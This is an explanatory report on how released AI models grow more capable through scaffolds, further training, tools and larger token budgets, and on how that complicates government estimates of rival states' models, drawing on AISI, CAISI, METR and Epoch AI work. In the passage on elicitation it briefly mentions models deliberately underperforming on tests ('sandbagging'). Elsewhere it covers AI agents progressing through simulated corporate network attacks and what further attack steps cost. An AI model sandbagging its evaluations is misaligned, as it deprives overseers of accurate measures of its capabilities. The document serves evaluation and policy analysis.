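# How AI models gain capability after release, and what that does to estimates of a rival's strength

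## What a released model is and who tries to measure a rival's

An AI model can become more capable after its release even though nobody alters the model itself. Most of the equipment that states are used to counting is different. A warship commissioned with eight guns still has roughly eight a year later. The navy can refit it, but that takes months in a dockyard, and a rival's analysts can photograph the ship and count again. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how Epoch AI runs one programming test. Its change log for February 2026 reports that Epoch AI upgraded the software around the models, the environment in which they worked and the limits on how much text they could process. When Epoch AI ran key models again, their scores rose significantly. Because Epoch AI changed several things at once, some of the rise may come from repairs to the test rather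 than better use of the models. Even so, an analyst who had filed the January scores would have held outdated figures by March, although the models were the same.

At least two governments, those of the US and the UK, now publish estimates of how strong other countries' models are. The usefulness of such an estimate depends on what the testers measured and what the rival can do with the model afterwards.

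### Weights and release

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again, building an answer piece by piece. The function's behavior depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers set by training. Computers train the model by running it on an enormous quantity of text, and later on tasks with checkable answers. After each batch, they shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have given a better result. The finished model is a set of files containing the weights, which stay the same unless somebody trains the model further.

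The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls and sells access to a service that takes in a user's text and returns text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the owner of a closed model can watch for misuse, tighten its safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up these options, because copies run on private systems that nobody monitors. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is a safeguard that remains in the published weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

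A release date marks when the public got access, and the developer will have had the model for some time before that. The date in an official estimate is therefore usually later than the date the capability first existed.

### Tokens, inference and benchmarks

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Running a finished model is called inference. Because every token uses computing power, evaluators usually set a token budget, the most text a model may process on one attempt at a task.

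These budgets are large for long tasks because an AI agent, a model set up to take actions as well as answer, processes the whole record of its work again at every step. At each step, the model issues a command, the software runs it, and the result is added to the record. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent takes 100 steps, the record ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or about 5 million in all. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. Rereading takes less computation when the text the model has already processed is stored, so Epoch AI sets two limits on its programming test, 20 million tokens for such rereading and 2 million for everything else.

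A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in Epoch AI's change log, has 500 tasks drawn from bugs and requests that users reported in 12 open-source programming projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, investigates, and edits the code. The evaluator then runs the project's own tests, and the score is the share of tasks on which the edited code passes. Ninety-three software developers checked the tasks, three per task, but Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% still contained errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

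Other benchmarks are closer to what a defence ministry would worry about. "The Last Ones", which AISI uses, simulates a company network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The score is the number of steps completed. The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a high score is much stronger evidence that a model can attack weakly defended systems than that it can attack hardened ones.

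Each of these tests produces a measured capability, which is one model's score under that test's settings and budget. Budgets vary widely. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, converted the limits in published evaluations to a common scale. The typical limit was about 64,000 tokens for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, and about 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of the programming test above. On some benchmarks, a larger budget changes the score very little. But if the score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats it as a lower bound on what the model can do. Readers cannot tell from the score alone which case applies.

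### Who makes the estimates

Intelligence agencies have done this kind of work the longest, and their conclusions about foreign models mostly stay classified. Some of their work with civilian testers is public. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes one example, a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). It brings together experts from several departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications.

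The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian body that leads the taskforce, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directs CAISI, among other tasks, to assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition, and to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and it coordinates with the Intelligence Community on evaluations and methods.

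President Trump's AI Action Plan separately directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models (the most capable of their time) from China, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In September 2025, NIST announced there an evaluation that compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

The centre has since changed its name again. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports an order for federal agencies to drop the words "artificial intelligence". The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists almost the same tasks as before, with "SI" in place of "AI". The assessments of Chinese models the centre published up to the summer of 2026 carry the name CAISI.

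Under the same task list, the centre is the industry's main contact in government and is supposed to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. These duties give it some reason to find that American models lead, and Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". The measurements may still be accurate, but readers have reason to check the test conditions before the press release. The centre's incentive is to rate a rival too low, whereas people tend to expect threat assessments to be alarmist.

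AISI, the British counterpart, was set up in 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. It uses automatically marked questions and tasks, simulated networks, attempts by experts to break a model's safeguards, and studies that compare people working with and without a model's help. Its stated mission does not mention adversaries. AISI tests Chinese open-weight models mainly to learn how long defenders have before capabilities now confined to closed models become available to everyone without the same safeguards. It acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the ceiling of what models can do.

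### Three objects of an estimate

The phrase "a rival's model" covers three quite different things, and how much an outsider can learn differs for each.

A released open-weight model is the easiest to examine, because the evaluator needs nobody's permission and can choose the hardware, the tools and the token budget. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, about three weeks later. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model without using the developers' own services. It could also have trained the models further to improve their performance, but it did not, and it says that its setup therefore probably understates their capabilities slightly. The obstacles to testing such models are mostly effort and money, though evaluators also cannot test methods that do not exist yet.

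Evaluators can use a closed model only on its owner's terms. The owner can see their requests, limit them, or replace the model without notice. Evaluators also measure the whole service, including any filters that block dangerous answers. If the owner cooperates, they can test the model without those filters, as UK AISI and CAISI did with American closed models for the comparisons in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes had less access to Kimi K3 itself, which was made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and before the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights. Because of the way the model was hosted, they could run only a selection of their tests. Their overall figure for its cyber capability was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks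 and had a wider margin of error than the figure for any other model in the comparison.

Outsiders cannot test an unreleased or military model. CAISI does examine some American models before release, but only by agreement with their developers; NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced such arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The think tank IFP complains that even in the United States, companies keep much of what they know about frontier capabilities secret for competitive reasons, and that briefings to policymakers are rare and sanitised. A rival's defence ministry has far less reason to be open. Estimates of its models must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as how many advanced chips the country has, how much electricity its data centres draw, what its researchers publish and what spies bring back. Most of that evidence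 concerns what went into a model and gives little direct information about what the model can do.

These objects overlap. A ministry can download an open-weight model, train it on classified material, connect it to its own tools and run it on far more computing power than any public evaluator would pay for. Foreign testers can examine the published weights, but that won't show them the ministry's version. They can be confident only that the ministry has at least the published model, since anyone can download it. Statements that a country's AI is a certain number of months behind generally concern released models, often in only one field. AISI's estimate of four to seven months, for instance, covers leading open-weight models on cyber tasks, and AISI warns against extending it to other capabilities.

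### The security dilemma

Errors in these estimates matter because states act on them. John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950, and international-relations scholars use it for a situation in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, or at least lead them to think so. The others respond with steps of their own, and all of them may end up less secure than when they began, though none intended an attack. The dilemma depends on uncertainty, because a purely defensive build-up would alarm nobody if each government could see exactly what its neighbour had and what it meant to do with it. Since no government can, each has to decide how much to allow for what it does not see. It risks being caught unprepared if it allows too little, and provoking the build-up it feared if it allows too much. Counting a neighbour's warships reduces the uncertainty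 about what it has, though not about what it intends, and the count stays accurate for a while.

It is unclear how much counting helps with AI models. One question is how far a government can trust a static estimate, meaning a judgement of a model's strength that is made once and not revised as the methods of using the model improve. The other is whether an outsider can work out a limit to the possible improvements, or whether a government must treat a rival's model as having no known ceiling.

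## Effective capability: what a model can do depends on what is built around it

If the weights alone settled what a model can do, an estimate of a rival's model would stay accurate until somebody changed the weights. They settle only part of it. Effective capability, meaning what a model can do for a particular user, depends on at least six things:

effective capability = f(weights, further training, scaffold, tools, token budget, task)

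Further training adjusts the weights after release. The scaffold is the software around the model that feeds it information, runs its actions and manages its memory. Tools are the things the scaffold lets the model use, such as a web browser, a programming environment or laboratory equipment. Capability also depends on the task, because a model that writes excellent code may be poor at chemistry.

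A benchmark score is the value of this function at a single point. Whoever runs the test chooses a setting for all six of its inputs, and changing any of them could change the score. When Epoch AI upgraded its programming test in February 2026, it changed the settings, and the scores rose although the weights were the same.

Readers often can't tell which point a published score comes from. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Many of those models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and often let the user switch this off. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on such models said whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim made without these settings is a claim about one testing configuration. They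 also show how small handicaps could compound. If a test has nine settings and each one leaves the model with 90% of its best performance, the model keeps 0.9⁹, or about 39%. This calculation treats the settings as independent, though they acknowledge that in practice one can make up for another. The audit did not cover government testers, who may report their settings more fully than academics do.

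Effective capability can also be lower than the score suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, mostly describes cases where scores overstate what models can do in practice. Models may have seen the test questions during training, and laboratory tasks leave out many of the complications of real work. In one study it cites, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed a lot of human effort before it could be used in a real project. A defence ministry could therefore get a better benchmark result from a model than its reported score, yet find the model less useful for the ministry's own work than that score suggests.

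### Why an old score can be too low

A claim that a rival's AI "has improved since the last assessment" may mean that the testers missed something the model could already do, that somebody invented a better way of using the model, or that the rival has a new model.

Suppose that in January, testers get 40% on a benchmark from a rival's model. A more determined team would have got 50% using methods that already existed. By December, researchers have published better methods, and the same model reaches 65%. The rival has also trained a successor, which scores 80% with the December methods. The January score now understates the rival's best system by 40 points. Ten of those points are the elicitation gap, the difference between the measured score and the best score that existing methods could have achieved. Another 15 come from methods invented after release, and the last 15 come from the successor.

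More effort in January would have removed only the first ten points. Predicting the next 15 would have required forecasting research that nobody had done yet, though testers could run the old model again later if they still had access to it. Predicting the successor would have required intelligence about the rival's training projects. A government that attributes all 40 points to "hidden capability" will probably spend its money in the wrong place.

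The elicitation gap is hard to measure because nobody knows for certain what the best existing method would have achieved. Evaluators try prompts, scaffolds and further training until time or money runs out. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a developer's own evaluation is therefore a lower bound, which an outsider with a better scaffold or more computing power can exceed. Further training does not fully solve the problem. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that a model trained to imitate human demonstrations might do better with strategies no human would use, and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". In some experiments, models have also underperformed on purpose, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "sandbagging". But the possibility of a gap is not evidence that it is large,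 and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that limitations in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much such effort adds. It ran versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, from small programming jobs to fixing a broken server, with up to 500,000 tokens per task. In a very simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on about 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, succeeded on 30%. METR then expanded the scaffold by adding tools for browsing and editing files and having the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, picked the best action. The success rate rose to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

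METR left the later GPT-4 Turbo out of the comparison because it probably had a different base model, so a higher score might have reflected a successor. The jump from 5% to 30% may overstate the gain after release. It includes training that OpenAI finished before releasing GPT-4, which anyone who tested the released model would already have counted, and METR spent only a day or two getting the raw version to work. The smaller step, from 30% to 38%, is closer to what an outside user could add. METR tentatively concluded that dramatically raising a model's capability is not easy once its developer has trained it competently for this kind of work. However, METR lacked full access to the weights and expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

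### Compute-equivalent gain

METR could compare its improvements because it ran all of them on the same tasks. Teams usually test on different tasks, and if one reports ten extra points in mathematics and another reports five in programming, nobody can say which is the bigger advance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, which is how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement.

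The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C, and record its score, p.
2. Add the enhancement and record the new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute with which a model without the enhancement would have scored p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have. Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on published papers and ran no experiments of their own. They looked for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. In such cases, the gain must be greater than the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's, so many of their figures are minimums.

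They sorted the methods into five classes. The table gives one example of each.

| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Train the model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Have the model reason step by step (chain of thought) | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
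| Scaffolding | An agent that explores several lines of action and learns from failed ones (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Choice of solution | Generate 100 solutions and submit the one a second model rates highest (verification) | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Train the model further on carefully cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | About 5 in science and engineering, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

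Most of the surveyed methods had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The often-repeated range of 5 to 20 times at under 1% of the cost comes from Epoch AI's summary, published under the same title. Further down, that page gives the typical range as 5 to 30.

Verification is an example of how such numbers are calculated. In a 2021 experiment, Karl Cobbe and colleagues used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, one with about 6 billion parameters and one with 175 billion. They had a model attempt 7,500 mathematical word problems, 100 times each, then trained a copy of it, the verifier, to predict which attempts were correct. At about 200 tokens per attempt, the verifier was trained on 7,500 × 100 × 200 = 150 million tokens. GPT-3's original training had used 300 billion, so the extra training took about 0.05% as much compute.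 On new problems, the model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose one. The small model with a verifier beat the large model without one, even though Cobbe and colleagues had trained the large model further on correct answers. Both models were originally trained on the same amount of text, so the compute used to train each is proportional to its size, and Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at 26. (The rounded sizes give 29, but the GPT-3 model of about that size has 6.7 billion parameters.) However, each answer takes about 200 times as much computing power with the verifier, because the system has to write and then check 100 solutions.

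This exchange is attractive to a state that can't afford to train the largest models. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, and 0.05% of that is $25,000. The figure leaves out labour, which can cost far more. In a later version of verification, people judged each step of the training solutions. This added only about 0.001% to the computing used in the original training, but the labelling took thousands of hours.

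### Problems with the measure

The size of the gain depends on the task as well as the method. Toolformer beat a model trained with 20 times its compute on some benchmarks, but it did not improve significantly at translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system. The techniques that OpenAI used to make GPT-3 follow instructions had a gain above 3,900 when human raters compared the answers, and none on many standard language benchmarks. Averaging such figures would not show how much stronger a model has become overall.

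A gain may also be large because extra training does little to raise scores on the benchmark. If the score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in training compute, an enhancement that adds Δ points has a gain of 10^(Δ/b). Davidson and colleagues applied this formula to the LATS agent on a set of multi-step research questions. The agent added 39 points and a tenfold increase in training compute added about 15, so the gain was 10^(39/15), or roughly 400. If the tenfold increase had added 30 points, the gain would have been only 20. They estimated the slope from just two data points and called the result very uncertain. For Minerva with majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits the most common answer, the formula gave a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark. They called some of the results in this set implausibly high. The gain has no meaning for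 a task that no model can do at all without enhancements, such as running equipment in a chemistry laboratory.

Davidson and colleagues' two estimates of the gain from chain of thought show how unreliable a single figure can be. The first estimate, above 9 on many benchmarks, came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had been trained on too little text for its size. More compute had therefore helped it less than it should have, which made chain of thought look better by comparison. When they repeated the calculation with a different family of models, they got gains of between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the result was meaningless. The second set of benchmarks contained less mathematics, which explains part of the difference. Selection also plays a role, since researchers who invent a method tend to publish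 the comparisons that favor it.

All these figures come from models that are long out of date, and it is hard to say whether they overstate or understate the gains for current models. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from enhancements, so the gains might have grown. But developers have since built some of the old enhancements into their products. Reasoning models are already trained to reason step by step, so telling one to do so probably adds much less than it did for PaLM. An analyst who multiplied a current model's score by the old gain would count the same improvement twice.

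How the gains combine matters most for anyone trying to estimate how far a rival could go. Four of the methods in the table improve mathematics, with gains of at least 20, 9, 26 and 67. If these gains multiplied, using all four methods would be equivalent to more than 300,000 times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues doubt that this happens and suspect that returns diminish when several methods serve the same task, but they had too little data to check. Their suspicion fits the case of AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, which added six enhancements one after another to a model with a billion parameters. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six steps lowered the score slightly. Together, the six were equivalent to about 6 times the training compute. However, the highest gains in the survey all came from combinations, although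 Davidson and colleagues put little confidence in those estimates. They list a ceiling on the total improvement as a subject for future research.

Even allowing for these objections, cheap methods have sometimes improved a model's performance on a particular kind of task as much as ten or more times the training compute would. Gains that large can make an old score misleading, but the multipliers are too unreliable to use for correcting estimates of a rival's general strength.

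### Forecasting the gains still to come

An analyst would like to know how much a model with fixed weights improves each year. Davidson and colleagues expected improvement to continue but didn't calculate a rate. Some methods seemed to them to offer only one-time gains. For example, once a system answers a question many times and submits the most common answer, there may not be a much better way to choose among the answers. The researchers saw more room for improvement in tools, agent designs and training data that models write themselves.

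SaferAI, which works on risk assessments of advanced models, attempted the forecast. Much like a defence analyst, it wanted to know how dangerous a model might become after its developer published the weights or a thief took them. Two researchers extended the 2023 survey to look for a trend in compute-equivalent gains over time. They arrived at "very rough estimates" and warned that the work contained "a lot of (not always well-justified) guess-work". They mainly concluded that the existing data are insufficient. They asked for experiments on how well different enhancements combine, and for direct tests of dangerous capabilities to replace the compute-equivalent gain on an imaginary average task. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, also lists post-training enhancements among the things that the science of evaluation does not yet understand.

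The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from training after the first, largest stage and from using more computing power when the model runs. Before that, they came mostly from larger models trained with more data and computing power in the first stage. The report also notes that the "effective capabilities" of reasoning models can change after their initial development, because they perform better when users allocate more computing power. This makes it more plausible that a model will become more capable than its first assessment indicated, but it doesn't show how quickly this happens. Many of the recent improvements reached users in new releases, so the trend combines better use of old models with the arrival of new ones.

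### Is a retrained model still the same model?

A laboratory can train a finished model to reason at length before it answers, as DeepSeek did when it made R1 from V3. This training changes the weights, so the result is a new model by a strict definition, though a looser one would count it as the old model with an enhancement. Under the strict definition, the improvement is not evidence of what the old model could do.

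The looser definition suits the question of what a rival could do with weights it already holds. A ministry that has downloaded a model can train it further, and if this costs 1% of the original training, an estimate that ignores further training omits something the ministry could easily do. METR used the looser definition when it counted the raw and the retrained GPT-4 as one model and excluded GPT-4 Turbo. The strict definition is better for deciding whether an old test result still applies, because the test needs repeating once somebody has changed the weights.

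No natural point separates an enhanced model from a successor. The further training in the survey cost from about 0.001% to about 10% of the original training, but the top of that range is not a threshold. The distinction matters less as the cost rises, because a state that can pay half the price of a new model can perhaps pay all of it. An analyst can avoid arguing over the name by recording which weights the laboratory started from and how much compute it added.

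The record should also show any other model the laboratory relied on. Microsoft researchers trained Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 10 for about 2.5% of the original training compute. The method only works for a developer with access to a better model, so it can help a country catch up but can't by itself put it ahead. Treating Orca's improvement as a capability its original weights already had would overstate what their owner could have done alone.

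### Does capability belong to the model or to the system?

GPT-5 is a model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. When someone uses ChatGPT to find a fact published this morning, that ability seems to come from the web access, since the weights date from before the fact existed. Davidson and colleagues describe a chemistry agent that synthesised several substances by combining several instances of GPT-4 with a liquid-handling robot, without which it could only have written instructions.

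But the same tools and scaffolding do little for a weak model. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate scaffold improved performance about as much as all of OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 did.

In general, there is no single correct way to divide a gain in performance between the model and the scaffold, because each one's share depends on which is upgraded first. For example, a weak model might score 5% alone and 6% with a good scaffold, while a strong model scores 20% alone and 50% with the same scaffold. Moving from the weak model alone to the strong model with the scaffold adds 45 points. If the user upgrades the model first, the model adds 15 points and the scaffold adds 30. If the user installs the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 1 point and the model adds 44.

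For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends assessing the configured system and the conditions it operates in. Foreign evaluators rarely can, because they don't see what a ministry has added to a published model. At best, they can put the weights into a system of their own. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes a similar difficulty for developers, who must test a model before they know what others will build around it. It proposes that they publish the result as a lower bound and disclose the test conditions. For an estimate of a rival's model, that would mean listing the scaffold, tools, token budget and further training next to the score, so that a later analyst can see which methods the testers never tried.

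## Inference compute: what more running time adds

The token budget is the easiest setting on such a list for a later user to change. Raising it takes money and computing power, but no further training or new tools. The user can use the extra computing power for one longer attempt or for many separate attempts from which somebody chooses a result.

In a longer attempt, the model reasons at greater length before it answers or, if it is an agent, takes more actions. It can try an idea and, if that fails, try another. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and the record of an agent's work soon exceeds this limit. McFadyen and colleagues got around the limit with compaction. Whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and the software replaced that part with the summary. The agent could then carry on for millions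 of tokens, though it lost any detail that the summary left out.

Separate attempts start from scratch, and they turn out differently because the software picks each token partly at random. The steps within an attempt must run in order, but separate attempts can run at the same time, so 100 attempts can take no longer than one if the user has enough hardware. However, no attempt benefits from what the others discovered, and somebody must decide which result to use.

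### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 18% after 10 attempts, 87% after 100 (1 − 0.98^100), and 98% after 200.

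By the same arithmetic, a tester can easily miss a rare success. AISI makes five attempts at each of its shorter cyber tasks. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, all five will fail about 90% of the time, and the tester will record the task as unsolved. A user who can pay for 100 attempts will probably solve it.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested a small open-weight model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on competition mathematics. The model found at least one correct solution to 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts per problem, and to 98.44% with 10,000. Using a hundred times the computing power therefore raised that share by about 15.5 percentage points.

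The formula applies to the probability of success on a single task, and using the average for a whole benchmark can be misleading. Suppose that a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts overall. If its chance is 2% on every task, 100 attempts at each will solve about 87% of the tasks. But if it succeeds 20% of the time on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, the average is still 2%, and even a million attempts at each would solve only 10% of them. On the others, every attempt fails for the same reason. Perhaps the model lacks a piece of knowledge, or the scaffold lacks a tool that the task requires.

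Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula overestimates success whenever it uses an average success rate for tasks of unequal difficulty. Extra attempts add little on the easy tasks, which the model would have solved anyway, or on the hardest. They also tested whether attempts at the same problem influence one another. Across five separate sessions with a small Llama model, the success rate on a given problem varied little more than chance would produce. Independence therefore seems a good assumption for a fixed mathematics problem, and the difficulty is estimating p. An attack on a live network could be different, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders and lower the odds of the next one.

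### Telling which answer is right

One success in 100 attempts helps little if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. In some fields this is easy to check, because people can run tests on a program or use software to verify a formal proof. Nobody has such a check for a forecast of what a foreign government will do next month.

Without a way to check the answers, the simplest method is to take the most common one. Bay and Yearick examined 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, all from a Llama model with about a billion parameters. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 answers was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%. The accuracy of the vote reached that level after about 64 answers and barely changed afterwards. As the number of answers grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often,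 so if that answer is wrong, adding more makes the wrong result more certain.

A second model can rate the answers instead, as the verifier in the GPT-3 experiment did. Brown and colleagues found that neither voting nor such ratings could reliably pick out the rare correct solutions that appear after thousands of attempts. When right answers are rare, even a fairly good check can accept more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the model is right 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, the check will accept about 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 29% chance of being right. Further attempts make it more likely that the check will accept something, but they don't improve the chance that an accepted answer is right.

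If acting on a wrong answer does harm, stopping early can be better than making more attempts. In a theoretical model in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), the expected value of further attempts peaks after very few and then declines. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ten leading models, working as agents, still failed to choose right answers they had produced.

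Repeated attempts help a model more when answers are easy to check. An estimate of a rival's model should therefore assume a larger gain from repeated attempts in programming, some mathematics and parts of cyber operations than in fields that depend on judgement.

### Long attempts on a simulated network

The best evidence on long attempts comes from AISI's simulated networks, or cyber ranges. In one of these, "The Last Ones", the agent starts with access to a simulated company network divided into four sections and has to extract protected data from an internal database. To reach the database, it must explore the network, find weaknesses, obtain credentials and move from one machine to the next. Each of the 32 steps depends on earlier ones, so an agent that gets stuck cannot skip ahead. The builders deliberately included an attack path, which a real network might not have.

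Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios*, tested seven models on this range and on a 7-step attack against an industrial control system. When they varied the token budget, progress rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps. They saw no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved progress by up to 59%. A gain of that size would take a model from an average of 10 steps to about 16.

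None of those seven models finished the longer attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run. Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model, averaged 16 steps with the same limit of 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete the industrial range. UK AISI and CAISI found that by July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had finished "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts.

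"No plateau" describes the general trend over the budgets tested, but it doesn't hold for every model. AISI thought that Mythos Preview would have continued to improve beyond 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues later checked five models' results on the range, counting a curve as flat if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Three curves were still rising at the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, had levelled off, apparently because it could get no further. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but with few steps left to complete.

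### What each further step costs

In tests with the security company Irregular, AISI found a similar pattern on shorter tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At the same rate, another 30 points would take about 5.6 more doublings, raising the budget to about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt.

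The cost of extra running time depends on the model. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range would cost roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the two Chinese models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. A ministry with its own data centre would pay for chips and electricity instead, and its stock of chips would limit how much it could run at once.

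Suppose a model averages 16 steps for $85 and gains six steps with every tenfold increase in tokens. If this log-linear trend continued, the model would average 22 steps for $850 and 28 for $8,500, and would reach all 32 at about $39,000. Each step would cost 47% more than the one before it. The full $39,000 might be too much for a criminal to spend on one attempt, but not for a state. Time could be the bigger obstacle, because the $39,000 run would be more than 460 times as long as the $85 one and most of its steps could not run in parallel. The calculation also assumes that later steps are no harder than earlier ones, which nobody has shown. Mythos Preview, a better model, averaged 22 steps without any increase in tokens. The hypothetical model would need ten times the budget to match that.

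A low price per run helps only if the model can do the task. A user could buy about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on "The Last Ones" than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and if it gets stuck at the same point each time, running it 70 times won't get it any further. DeepSeek does save money on tasks that both models can do. When AISI compared tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, the average cost was $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek.

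Irregular proposes judging such spending by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On AISI's shorter tasks, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. If 2% of such attempts succeeded, each success would cost $500. The cost per success is high when the budget for each attempt is very small, because hardly any attempts get far enough to succeed, and also when it is very large, because the user keeps paying after the model has made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular found that it was lowest at a budget in between. A state that cares about one particular target may well spend more than that on each attempt.

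### Where more tokens stop helping

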